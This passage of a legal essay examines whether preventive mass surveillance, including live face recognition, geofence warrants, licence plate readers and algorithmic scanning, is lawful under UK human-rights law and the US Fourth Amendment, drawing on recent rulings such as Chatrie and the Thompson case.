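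However, the Court of Appeal also called it "crucial" that the system deleted unmatched people's data almost instantly, before any human could see it. A preventive regime that stored recordings to spot months of preparation could not rely on that safeguard. The ruling also predates *Glukhin*, which demanded the highest level of justification. The two rulings may be compatible, because Russian police were looking for Glukhin, whereas the Welsh police had no interest in Bridges.

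### The challenge to London's policy

In February 2024, Shaun Thompson walked past a police camera near London Bridge. Face recognition software matched him to his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly causing Thompson grievous bodily harm. The officers who stopped Thompson doubted that he was the wanted man, but they questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued the Metropolitan Police.

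The force introduced a new policy in September 2024 and agreed to pay Thompson a settlement over his original claim. The court therefore ruled only on the new policy, and on April 21, 2026 it dismissed the challenge. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), police may use live face recognition only in three situations:

1. in hotspots for crime or missing people;
2. to protect major events and critical infrastructure;
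3. where specific intelligence indicates that a wanted or missing person is likely to be present.

A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 meters across where crime, or the rate at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police district. The claimants' expert calculated that hotspots and the routes to them covered 85 percent of London, or 62 percent when he counted only roads and paths. The police replied that the parts of hotspots where they could put cameras made up 7.6 percent of the city.

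Holgate and Farbey considered this dispute irrelevant because they saw "no inherent link" between the area a policy covers and whether it is lawful. They asked whether rules governed officers' decisions or officers could act on a whim. They found the policy lawful because it restricted the purposes, watchlists and locations, and required an authorizing officer to find each use proportionate.

Under this approach, a policy can cover most of a city and still be precise enough to count as law. The claimants did not raise proportionality, the question of whether such a policy goes too far. Page (2026) examines what this narrow challenge left unanswered in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, and Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues identify five issues that the claimants had not properly pleaded. The judges could not decide, for example, whether police may reuse one watchlist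 in different parts of London. They also declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon in south London, because that would have been speculation, so the case is weak support for a permanent network.

Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal would follow, but its progress is unclear.

### How much British police use it

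From September 2024 to May 2025, London police scanned about 1.7 million faces in 130 deployments, according to evidence in the Thompson case. On average, a watchlist had 15,537 entries, and the cameras found about nine of the people on it (0.06 percent), or one for roughly every 1,400 faces scanned.

False alerts are rare. The police recorded only 12 between January 1 and October 10, 2025. But longer watchlists produce more of them. In 2023 tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the software wrongly flagged one face in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. If errors kept rising in proportion to the length of the list, a database of 80 million people would produce more than one false match for every passerby. The police have since adopted a stricter setting, and better software would also help, but London's record with short lists is poor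 evidence that identifying a whole population would work.

Under the policy, the watchlists can include people suspected of theft, fraud or immigration offenses, as well as violence. Police can therefore use the cameras for immigration enforcement in a hotspot where immigration offenses are a main concern.

Police use of face recognition is growing quickly. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including those of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. Crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the previous year, but without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, it is hard to tell how much the cameras contributed. The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of face recognition vans in England and Wales.

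At London's Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or registration rules. Most of these stops were checks on people with a criminal past, which is closer to prevention than to catching fugitives. When police in Nottinghamshire planned to introduce the cameras, eight civil society groups called on them to stop, objecting that the technology treats everyone as a suspect (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live*).

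### The law Britain plans to pass

On November 4, 2026, the government announced a law specifically on police face recognition. An independent watchdog would oversee how police use face recognition and future technologies, and could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. Police would need independent tests of their software for bias by age, gender or race. The government also plans a binding code of practice for police and a separate one for businesses such as shops.

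The law would require face recognition to be proportionate and "intelligence led". The Home Office says this means using it only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". This threshold is low, because with 15,000 people on a watchlist, police could believe almost every day that one of them might be in the center of Croydon. The Home Office presents the Croydon pilot as a success in the same announcement, so it probably does not intend to ban fixed cameras.

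Parliament could adopt stricter wording that requires intelligence about a particular person and place, which would end most scanning of crime hotspots. In the South Wales case, Bridges' lawyers argued that police should need a reasonable suspicion or real probability that the people they sought might be at the location. The courts did not consider this necessary, so a strict statute would protect the public better than the case law.

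Even the looser rule would be a poor basis for permanent general scanning, because officers would have to believe that wanted people could be in every village at every hour.

But the rule, as announced, covers only police use of face recognition. Like the AI Act, it would not stop police from using software that flags suspicious behavior without identifying anyone, although the watchdog could oversee that use.

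## When does tracking people in public become a search under the Fourth Amendment?

American judges first have to decide whether tracking people in public is a search, while European judges mostly argue about how police may use face recognition. American judges now disagree about whether it is a search to use systems that record everyone and let police search the records later.

### Two old rules that favor surveillance

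Until the 1960s, the Supreme Court mainly found searches where officials had physically intruded on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), federal agents had recorded a man's calls with a device on the outside of a public phone booth. The Court held that this was a search even though the agents had not trespassed. Under the test that grew out of *Katz*, the Fourth Amendment protects what a person tries to keep private if society accepts the expectation of privacy as reasonable.

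A government could seemingly get around the test by announcing that it will film everyone from next year, and then arguing that nobody can reasonably expect privacy any more. The Court has resisted this by trying to preserve the "degree of privacy against government" that people had when the country adopted the amendment in 1791.

Two rules from the following years made surveillance much easier. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court found no search, because a driver on public roads is in plain view. The defendant warned that police could then monitor any citizen around the clock. The Court replied that different principles might apply if police adopted "dragnet type" practices.

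The other rule, the third-party doctrine, concerns records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks they give a bank or phone numbers they dial, because they voluntarily give this information to a company and take the risk that the company will pass it on.

If these rules had no limits, a preventive surveillance regime would face few constitutional barriers outside the home. The government could use street cameras to record what anyone could see, and it could obtain from companies whatever their customers had told them.

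### When following someone becomes too easy

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police put a GPS tracker on a suspect's car and monitored it for 28 days. The Court held that this was a search because attaching the device was a trespass. Five justices, in two separate opinions, also thought that tracking him for that long invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, even on public roads. Following a driver day and night used to take teams of officers, so police rarely did it, and people could reasonably expect that nobody was recording every trip they made. On this view, the cost of surveillance had protected privacy, so using technology that removes that cost can make otherwise lawful watching a search.

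The Court applied this idea to phones in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating store robberies had obtained Timothy Carpenter's cell-site records, which show the towers his phone connected to. The records located the phone about 101 times a day, but only to within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that people carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, and that phone companies keep records on everyone, so police can reconstruct a person's past movements after that person becomes a suspect. The third-party doctrine did not apply, because people need a phone to take part in modern life, and carrying one is hardly a decision to share their movements.

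The Court left open whether obtaining less than seven days of records is a search. It also said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* relies on that passage to defend the company's license plate readers. But a network whose software reads every passing car's plate and builds a searchable history is very different from a conventional security camera.

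### Nineteen phones near a credit union

*Chatrie v. United States*, which the US Supreme Court decided on June 29, 2026, is now the most important case on tracking people. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police could not identify him, but he seemed to have been using a phone, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant, which orders a company to reveal whose phones were in a particular area at a particular time. Google received its first such warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

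The warrant covered Location History, a Google service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 meters, and could tell which floor of a building it was on. The search had three steps:

1. Google gave police location data, without names, for every phone found within 150 meters of the credit union during one hour. There were 19 users.
2. Police chose nine of them. Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle, still without names.
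3. Police chose three of the nine, and Google gave their names, email addresses and phone numbers. One was Okello Chatrie, whom a grand jury later charged with the robbery.

The warrant set no criteria for choosing which users to investigate further. Officers first asked for more data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted, as Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out. The data on three of the final nine showed trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

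Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected the government's argument that obtaining two hours of someone's movements reveals too little to be a search. She reasoned that even a short record can show that someone visited a psychiatrist or a criminal defense lawyer, and that a geofence lets police pick an event, such as a political rally, and see who came. She also rejected a minimum size for intrusions under the Fourth Amendment, because an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house.

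The majority therefore refused to give police a grace period. Kagan asked whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could request a whole morning's data and then, after a half-hour gap, another six hours' worth.

For a preventive regime, the most important part of her reasoning concerns the database behind the request. Because the government could look up anyone's movements, in public or in private, it had "a virtual panopticon with which to scrutinize its citizens' activities". Requesting only two hours of data did not make the intrusion smaller, since police could use hindsight to choose which two hours they wanted. The same objection would apply to a government that recorded everyone but promised to view only a few minutes of anyone's life.

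The government also relied on the third-party doctrine. Users have to switch Location History on, and the government said only about a third of Google's account holders had done so. Kagan answered that Google prompts people repeatedly and warns Android users that their phones will not "work correctly" without it. Almost everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something, so they do not give up their privacy by using its ordinary functions. The state would have an even weaker argument about Bostrom's freedom tag, because the law would require people to wear it.

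### What the ruling leaves open

A search can still be lawful, and the Court did not decide whether this one was. It sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to decide whether the warrant met the probable cause and particularity requirements at each step. Chatrie argues that the first step amounted to a general warrant, the kind of open-ended permission to search that the framers wrote the Fourth Amendment to abolish. Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held the second and third steps unlawful because officers, not a judge, decided whose data to examine. The majority said its ruling does not prevent warrantless geofence searches in emergencies.

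A federal judge in Mississippi soon went further on a similar technique, the "tower dump," which police often use to obtain records of all the phones that connected to a cell tower near a crime. On August 5, 2026, Judge Carlton Reeves upheld a magistrate's refusal to issue warrants for tower dumps, as Court Watch's *Judge Rules Tower Dumps Search Inherently Unconstitutional* reports. If higher courts agree that such warrants are always invalid, a judge's approval could not make a search that starts with everybody legal. But Reeves's ruling does not bind other courts, and NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether police can write a valid geofence warrant.

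*Chatrie* is also narrower than the six-to-three vote suggests. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that police had searched Chatrie's data but would abandon the *Katz* test, which he thinks leaves judges to guess what privacy people expect or ought to expect. He focused instead on whether the data belonged to Chatrie. Google's terms described it as "your" information and let users edit, export or delete it, so Gorsuch considered it one of Chatrie's "effects", which the Fourth Amendment protects, even though Google stored it. This reasoning would help little in a challenge to a city's own cameras, because pedestrians do not own the footage. Opponents of a camera network might therefore need the votes of all five other justices in the majority.

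Justice Samuel Alito's dissent emphasized that police had learned much less about Chatrie than about Carpenter. They had obtained two hours of data from around a public place, through a service Chatrie had chosen to use. Alito thought legislatures should be mainly responsible for regulating new technology. He also complained that the majority's rule depends only on whether police can easily obtain location information with a technology that did not exist in "an earlier age". That description would cover a network of smart cameras, so opponents of such a network may quote him, although a dissent's account of the majority's rule is not binding.

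Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with much of Alito's analysis but not with his hostility to *Carpenter*. She dissented because Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements. Her dissent suggests she might also reject a claim about street cameras.

### Planes over Baltimore, cameras on poles

The majority in *Chatrie* gave judges reasons to decide a camera case either way. It distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper had been used only on public roads, while phones follow people indoors. A government could argue that *Knotts* covers its street cameras because they also track people only in public. Its opponents could reply that the five justices in *Jones* were worried about the tracking of a car on public roads, and that *Carpenter* protects "the whole of" a person's physical movements.

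The opponents' best precedent is *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, from 2021. Planes with powerful cameras filmed about 90 percent of Baltimore for an estimated 12 hours a day during a six-month pilot, according to Yu, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The images showed people and cars only as "pixelated dots", according to *En Banc Court Shoots Down Aerial Surveillance Program* (2021), and darkness or bad weather interrupted the filming. Police kept the images for 45 days and used them to trace the dots to and from crime scenes.

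A divided panel of the Fourth Circuit first found no search, but the full court reversed by eight votes to seven. The majority reasoned that police could identify a person who appeared only as a dot by following the dot's movements, for instance by seeing which house it left in the morning. Police therefore could not avoid the Fourth Amendment by recording people too blurrily to recognize. The same argument would weaken Bostrom's plan to blur faces until investigators need them, because a record of someone's movements would often reveal who they are.

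That same summer another federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, ruled for the government in *United States v. Tuggle*. Investigators had fixed three cameras to utility poles and filmed the outside of the Illinois home of Travis Tuggle, a suspected drug dealer, for about 18 months without a warrant. The court held that this was not a search because the cameras recorded only what a passerby could see and covered one place instead of following Tuggle around. The judges did worry about where the case law was heading.

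The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the cameras in Tuggle produced a long record of one driveway, while Baltimore's planes could follow anyone from place to place. A preventive regime would need to follow people this way, since a person who buys chemicals in one district and mixes them in another may look harmless in any one camera's footage.

### How many cameras make a dragnet?

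License plate readers fall between pole cameras and planes. The most detailed ruling on them is *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Norfolk has 176 Flock cameras in 75 clusters, spread over 66 square miles, and police can also use data from 43 privately run cameras. The cameras are meant to photograph every passing car. Software reads the plate, records features such as roof racks and bumper stickers, and alerts police to any car on a "hotlist". The system normally keeps the data for 21 days.

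Two residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city. Over four and a half months in early 2025, the cameras had photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. On an average day, the system read each plate in full two or three times. When it read a plate several times in a day, the readings were typically 45 to 50 minutes and a few miles apart.

In January 2026 the judge ruled for the city, because the cameras did not capture the whole of anyone's movements. But he accepted that a denser network could become unconstitutional at some point, and said that in Norfolk that point was "not today". The ruling is an uncomfortable precedent for a preventive regime, because a network meant to catch every attacker could not have the large gaps that led the judge to rule for Norfolk.

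The residents have appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which decided the Baltimore case. Their lawyers, Soyfer and Frommer (2026), filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* on April 13, and privacy groups including EPIC (2026) filed supporting briefs a week later, all before *Chatrie*. Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* that the appeal was still pending in October.

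By then another federal judge had relied on *Chatrie* to rule against a plate-reader search. In May 2026 a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, searched Flock's national database for Melisa Kyle's car, mainly because it had a California plate. The database showed more than 50 sightings in several states over a month. He stopped Kyle, questioned her about her travels and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. On October 1, Judge Sara Hill held that the deputy had needed a warrant and threw out the evidence. She wrote that plate readers become a constitutional problem when police can passively record people's whereabouts over a long period and use the information for any purpose.

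Other judges have not followed her. In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama called her reasoning unpersuasive (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). He thought the cameras gave only a "snapshot" of a car on a public road, and that courts should not speculate about what Flock might be able to do in future. An Ohio court also decided that police need no warrant for the data (Frank, 2026, *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants*). Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) describes such challenges as almost uniformly unsuccessful. But Tokson (2026), a law professor, argues in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that recent cases suggest the cameras are unconstitutional.

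| Technology | What it recorded | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|
| Cell-site records (*Carpenter*) | A phone's rough location, about 101 times a day | Yes |
| Google Location History (*Chatrie*) | A phone's location to about 20 meters, some 720 times a day | Yes |
| Planes over Baltimore | Movements outdoors across most of the city, about 12 hours a day | Yes |
| Pole cameras (*Tuggle*) | The outside of one home for about 18 months | No |
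| Norfolk's plate readers | Each plaintiff's full plate, two or three times a day | No |
| Flock's national database (*Kyle*) | One car, more than 50 times in a month | Yes |

Kyle won and Schmidt and Arrington lost, even though Norfolk's cameras photographed the two of them more often in an average month than Flock's network recorded Kyle, so the number of sightings does not explain these results. Hill was ruling on a particular search by an officer who had no good reason for it, and she could rely on *Chatrie*.

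*Chatrie* helps the Norfolk plaintiffs because the Court rejected the idea that a small amount of data is harmless. But that case involved an almost complete database, from which police could select any two hours. A judge who thinks Norfolk's cameras miss most of what people do can still distinguish the case. The Fourth Circuit could reasonably decide the appeal either way. A network that recorded nearly every street would be much closer to Baltimore's planes, and the government would probably lose under the precedent on those planes in the five states the Fourth Circuit covers, though the question is more open elsewhere.

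### Faces and freedom tags

American courts do not appear to have decided whether live face recognition in a public place is a search. In a 1973 case about voice recordings, the Supreme Court said that nobody can reasonably expect "that his face will be a mystery to the world". Police would therefore probably not be conducting a search under current law if they used a single camera that compared passersby with a short watchlist and immediately deleted the data of everyone who did not match, as London's police cameras do.

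A city-wide network that named people and stored where they went would produce the kind of record that concerned the Court in *Carpenter*. It would also be harder to avoid than phone or car tracking, because people can leave a phone or car at home but can't leave their face behind. The government's best reply is that the cameras don't follow people into their homes. That reply would be weaker if the network also covered clinics, churches and offices.

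Making people wear Bostrom's freedom tag would almost certainly be a search, because the tag would record their locations and conversations, even inside every building they entered. The Supreme Court also held in *Grady v. North Carolina* (2015) that a state conducts a search when it attaches a tracking device to someone's body without consent. That case concerned a convicted sex offender, and the Court left the state courts to decide whether the search was reasonable.

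### Buying what police could not demand

Officials who would need a warrant to demand data from a company may try to buy it instead. Apps collect location data and sell it to brokers, and American agencies have bought data from those brokers. According to Criminal Legal News, Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, compared this to police without a warrant paying a landlord a hundred dollars to let them into a tenant's home.

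The wording of *Chatrie* supports both sides of the question of whether police conduct a search when they buy location data. In one passage, the majority wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" the data from a company, which does not describe a purchase. In another, it wrote that police conduct a search when they "acquire" the data, which includes buying it. The reasoning favors the second reading. If people do not truly share their movements with Google by using a phone, it is hard to see why they would share them with a broker they have never heard of. Gorsuch's property approach might give a different answer where an app's terms openly allow the company to sell the data.

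Until the Supreme Court decides, agencies can argue that buying data is not a search. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate did not vote on it.

The same gap could help a government assemble a preventive regime from private systems. According to Sanders, a Texas sheriff's office used Flock's network in May 2025 to search 83,000 cameras nationwide for one woman who officers said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said they were trying to get her to a hospital. If the state only bought access to networks that shops, landlords and towns had built for their own reasons, it could claim that it had never set up mass surveillance. That claim would be weak if officials had asked the companies to collect the data, because the Fourth Amendment also covers private parties who act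 as the government's agents.

### Who can stop an unlawful search

Courts usually remedy an unlawful search by excluding the evidence from a criminal trial, but they make an exception if police relied in good faith on a warrant later found invalid. NC Criminal Law expects this exception to defeat Chatrie, which would leave his conviction in place despite the landmark ruling in his favor. Alito argued that the exception would protect every officer who had used a similar warrant, since the Court had never told them what such warrants should look like.

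The Supreme Court held in *Illinois v. Krull* (1987) that the good-faith exception also covers officers who reasonably rely on a statute, even if a court later strikes the statute down. This is especially useful to a government with a new program. If Congress authorized preventive surveillance, prosecutors could probably use much of the evidence gathered before a court ruled against the law.

People can also sue for damages, but qualified immunity protects officials unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. As long as judges disagree about whether using a camera network is a search, an officer who used one could usually argue that the law was unclear.

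That leaves lawsuits asking a court to order the government to stop. Plaintiffs in these suits need standing, meaning an actual or imminent injury of their own. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law on foreign intelligence surveillance. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certain to do so. The European Court of Human Rights applies a less strict test to such complaints.

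*Clapper* would be less of an obstacle to people who know that cameras are recording them. Norfolk argued that Schmidt and Arrington had suffered no injury because police had never searched for their plates outside the lawsuit, but the judge held that they could still challenge the taking and storing of the photographs. Baltimore ended its flights and deleted most of the images, but the court still ruled on the case because police had kept the images that proved useful, according to Justia's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). An openly announced program that filmed everybody would therefore be fairly easy to challenge, while a secret program that used software to analyze purchased data might be harder to challenge because nobody could prove that it included them.

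### State and city limits

Legislatures can restrict face recognition without waiting for judges to agree on what a search is. San Francisco banned its police from using it in 2019, and other cities followed. Washington State passed a law in 2020 that generally requires a warrant to use face recognition for ongoing surveillance or live identification, except in emergencies. Maine adopted a broad ban on government use in 2021, with exceptions such as investigating serious crimes.

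Because of a Virginia law that took effect in July 2025, Norfolk now generally keeps plate data for 21 days instead of 30 and shares it only with other police agencies in the state. According to Tokson, more than 80 cities have canceled or declined to renew plate-reader contracts after protests and reports that officers had used the readers to stalk women.

State and city limits do not bind federal agencies, which would be the most likely to run a preventive regime. A city could deprive such a regime of local footage by refusing to install cameras, but it could not stop federal officials from installing their own on federal property or buying data from nearby shops.

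## Does the law count a scan that no human sees?

In a preventive regime, software would inspect nearly all the recordings, and officers would see only what it flagged. A government could argue that it had not intruded on the privacy of people who weren't flagged, because nobody had looked at them. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, made this argument about intercepted communications in a 2005 *Washington Post* article. He reasoned that a computer is not sentient, and that by sifting messages it keeps most of them from human readers.

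If American courts agreed that a scan no human sees does not invade privacy, the scan would not be a search under the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court has already accepted a similar argument about drug-sniffing dogs.

### Dogs that detect only drugs

In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Court said that police do not conduct a search when they let a trained dog sniff a traveler's luggage, because the sniff shows only whether the bag contains illegal drugs. A year later, in *United States v. Jacobsen*, it said the same about a chemical test that showed only whether a white powder was cocaine.

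The fullest statement of the rule is in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005). A state trooper stopped Roy Caballes for speeding. While the trooper wrote a warning ticket, a colleague walked a dog around the car. The dog alerted at the trunk, where the officers found marijuana. The Court assumed that the officers had no reason to suspect Caballes of anything but speeding, and held by six votes to two that they did not need further suspicion to use the dog.

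The Fourth Amendment protects only legitimate interests in privacy. Nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding contraband, because the law forbids possessing it. People who carry nothing illegal lose no privacy, because a dog that sniffs for contraband does not reveal what else is in their bags. By this logic, it makes no difference whether police check one car or a million.

In his 1984 *Jacobsen* dissent, which *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) discusses, Justice William Brennan imagined a device that instantly detected whether a person was carrying cocaine. He warned that police could cruise through a neighborhood and identify every home that contained the drug without violating the Constitution. If the device detected homemade biological weapons instead, the search he feared would be close to what a preventive regime is meant to do.

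### Sensing what is inside a home

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents in a parked car pointed a thermal imager at a house to look for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, although the image showed little more than which parts of the house were warm. The rule covers devices that the public does not generally use and that reveal details of a home police could once have learned only by going in.

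In *Caballes*, the Supreme Court distinguished a drug-sniffing dog from the thermal imager in *Kyllo* because the imager could also detect lawful activity, such as the hour when "the lady of the house takes her daily sauna and bath". This reasoning does not distinguish the dog from a device in the street that detects only contraband inside a house, because that device would reveal no lawful activity either.

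*Florida v. Jardines* (2013) only partly closes the gap. Police took a dog to the front porch of a house, where it smelled marijuana growing inside. Five justices held that this was a search because visitors have implied permission to walk up and knock, but not to bring a dog to look for evidence. Their reasoning depends on the officers being on the property, so it would not cover a sensor in a passing van. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues in the majority would also have relied on privacy, treating the dog like the thermal imager in *Kyllo*.

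In *Chatrie*, the US Supreme Court rejected the government's suggestion that obtaining someone's location data might be a search only if the person turned out to have gone home. "Whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds," Kagan wrote, because officers cannot know the result in advance. This does not overrule *Caballes*, which depends on what a dog sniff can reveal, not on what the dog smells in a particular car. But under *Chatrie*, a government cannot defend a scan of someone's home just by pointing out that the software found nothing there.

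### When the dog is wrong

Justice David Souter dissented in *Caballes* because he thought the infallible drug-sniffing dog was a legal fiction. He cited court decisions about dogs that had often alerted wrongly, and a study in which dogs in artificial tests gave false positives 12.5 to 60 percent of the time. When a dog is wrong, officers search a trunk that holds only lawful belongings. Souter therefore considered the sniff the first step of a search, and warned that the Court's rule would let police use dogs to check cars in parking garages and pedestrians on sidewalks without any suspicion.

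The majority answered that Caballes had presented no evidence about error rates, and that a false alert does not in itself reveal anything private. The second point is correct but narrow, because police use alerts to justify looking further. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a law review essay, opens with the case of Randal Reid. Police arrested him on a Georgia highway after face recognition software matched him to a thief who had stolen purses in Louisiana, a state Reid had never visited.

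Even at a false-alert rate of 12.5 percent, the lowest in the study Souter cited, scanning a million innocent pedestrians would produce 125,000 false alerts. Keeping that number below ten would require an error rate more than 12,000 times lower. Engineers may achieve that for a well-defined object such as a gun. But for preparations that nobody has yet seen, they would have few real examples to test the software on, so a court would have little evidence that it was reliable.

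### Could software find only contraband?

A few sensors might fit the *Caballes* rule. Federal law forbids possessing the smallpox virus without government authority, so a subway station detector that responded only to the virus would reveal almost nothing lawful. The same could be true of a nerve agent detector.

Software that classifies what people are doing is different, because most of what it analyzes is legal. Incubators, pipettes and vials are not contraband, and neither are intentions. A student growing harmless bacteria may make the same hand movements as someone growing a dangerous strain, so an alert would show only that someone's lawful behavior resembled preparation for an attack. An officer would then have to look at the recording, and perhaps at the person's purchases and messages, to find out whether it was.

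*Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), a student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, illustrates the problem with the example of a man who buys fertilizer and a large truck and emails someone at a Lebanese address. An algorithm flags him, and an agent pulls his bank records, purchases, browsing and contacts. The man was asking his uncle how to expand his farm, but by the time the agent learns this, the agent also knows the man's religion and that he is having an affair.

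The note nevertheless defends algorithmic searches that meet four conditions, which it takes from the dog cases:

1. The software gets its data without intruding on a constitutionally protected area.
2. It recognizes only illegal activity.
3. No human sees private information until the alert has established probable cause.
4. It has a low rate of false positives.

Bostrom's freedom tag fails the first condition once its wearer goes home. By the note's own account, feeding a couple's bedroom conversations into such a program would be unconstitutional. A camera in a public square might meet the first condition, but its software would still have trouble meeting the second. The third is also hard to meet, because the officers in Bostrom's scheme watch the feed to find out whether there is cause for concern.

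*Filtered Dragnets* is more favorable to software that works backward from a crime. It defends systems that search everyone's data for the distinctive details of an offense, identify a person to police only when there is a high probability of guilt, and withhold everything irrelevant. DNA matching can work this way. Surveillance meant to prevent crimes could filter its results in the same way, but it would have no crime scene from which to take the details.

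The article also gives a reason to doubt that privacy is the main issue. If machines detected every offense, and the law made nearly everybody guilty of something, officials could choose whom to punish. It proposes allowing such systems only if police use them evenhandedly and arrest people only for truly serious wrongdoing. A system that searched only for weapons of mass destruction would easily meet the second requirement. But an update could make the same cameras and software look for drugs or protesters, so courts would need a way to check that the target had not changed.

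### How much does a computer search?

Most American disputes about machine inspection concern databases. A keyword warrant, for example, requires a search engine company to scan all its users' queries for a term, such as a victim's address, and give police the matches (Owens, 2026). In September 2025, federal investigators used a similar method with ChatGPT. A suspect in a child exploitation case had told an undercover agent about asking the chatbot what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), the investigators obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user who had typed that prompt.

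Kerr (2026), in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, argues that whether a scan searches one person's chats or everybody's depends on what the filter exposes to human observation, not on how much data passes through it. What the output implies also counts, so if police ask for everyone at an address who searched for an abortion clinic and get no names, they have still learned something about each person there. But a filter narrow enough to match only one strange question about Sherlock Holmes reveals almost nothing about other users. Kerr's test would help a preventive surveillance regime whose alerts were rare and specific.

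In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took the opposite view and held that geofence warrants are general warrants, partly because Google had to go through the records of all its Location History users to find the few near a crime scene. On that view, scanning everyone's records counts as searching everyone, and no judge could authorize it. Kerr hoped that *Chatrie* might resolve the disagreement, as he wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Final Version, "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"* (2026). But the Supreme Court left the question to the lower court.

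Judges also disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that only software has inspected. Google's software can flag an image as matching known child abuse material without any employee opening the file. The Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that police then need a warrant to open it, because viewing the image gives them more information than the match did. Other appeals courts have allowed police to look without one, and a ruling in March 2026 deepened the split, according to The American Spectator's *What Google Finds, the Government Sees*. The Ninth Circuit's approach would complicate a preventive regime, because if a machine's inspection doesn't count as anyone seeing the data, the officer who opens the alert is the first to intrude and needs a justification.

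### AI as the searcher

The most detailed American rulings on automated inspection come from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises intelligence agencies largely in secret. They concern Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect from American companies the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review*, describes how the court approved automated processing by the National Security Agency in 2023 and a similar CIA tool in 2024.

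The court allowed machines to label and organize raw messages without meeting the rules for a query, which require an analyst to have a fact-based reason before searching. It considered this processing much less intrusive than human review, and thought it might even protect privacy. But under the NSA's rules, an action is no longer mere processing if it presents information to a human, as an alert to an officer about a possible bomb maker would. The same is true if the machine itself uses the information for "investigative, intelligence analysis, or preventative purposes", as it would by locking a door or freezing a bank account on its own.

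The court also would not assume that harm requires a human. It gave the example of an algorithm that puts an American on a no-fly list without human involvement. This is a good objection to Posner's argument, because the passenger cannot fly whether or not a sentient being made the decision.

The Texas note's defense of the argument depends on whether information becomes observable outside the machine. It treats data that stays inside as inert, unlike an alert or an entry on a no-fly list. According to the note, Kerr leaves AI queries out of his own test because it is hard to know what happens inside such a system. The note's answer is that only what enters and leaves the system matters.

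That argument is reasonably convincing for a scan that immediately deletes everything, but less so if the state keeps the recordings, because officials could search them later with a different filter. That power also troubled the majority in *Chatrie*. The Section 702 rulings are also weak support for scanning a whole population at home, because they depend on a database that agencies build by targeting foreigners.

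Some scholars want the law to protect the conclusions machines draw about people. *From Data to Decisions* proposes treating AI inferences as "effects", the category into which Justice Gorsuch put Chatrie's location data. The government could then need a warrant to obtain a prediction about someone even if it had bought the underlying data legally. *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* proposes that judges consider whether a human takes part in enforcement and whether civilians oversee the program. No court appears to have adopted either proposal for public cameras. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service described the case law on AI surveillance as still in its infancy.

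### The German driver whom nobody was looking for

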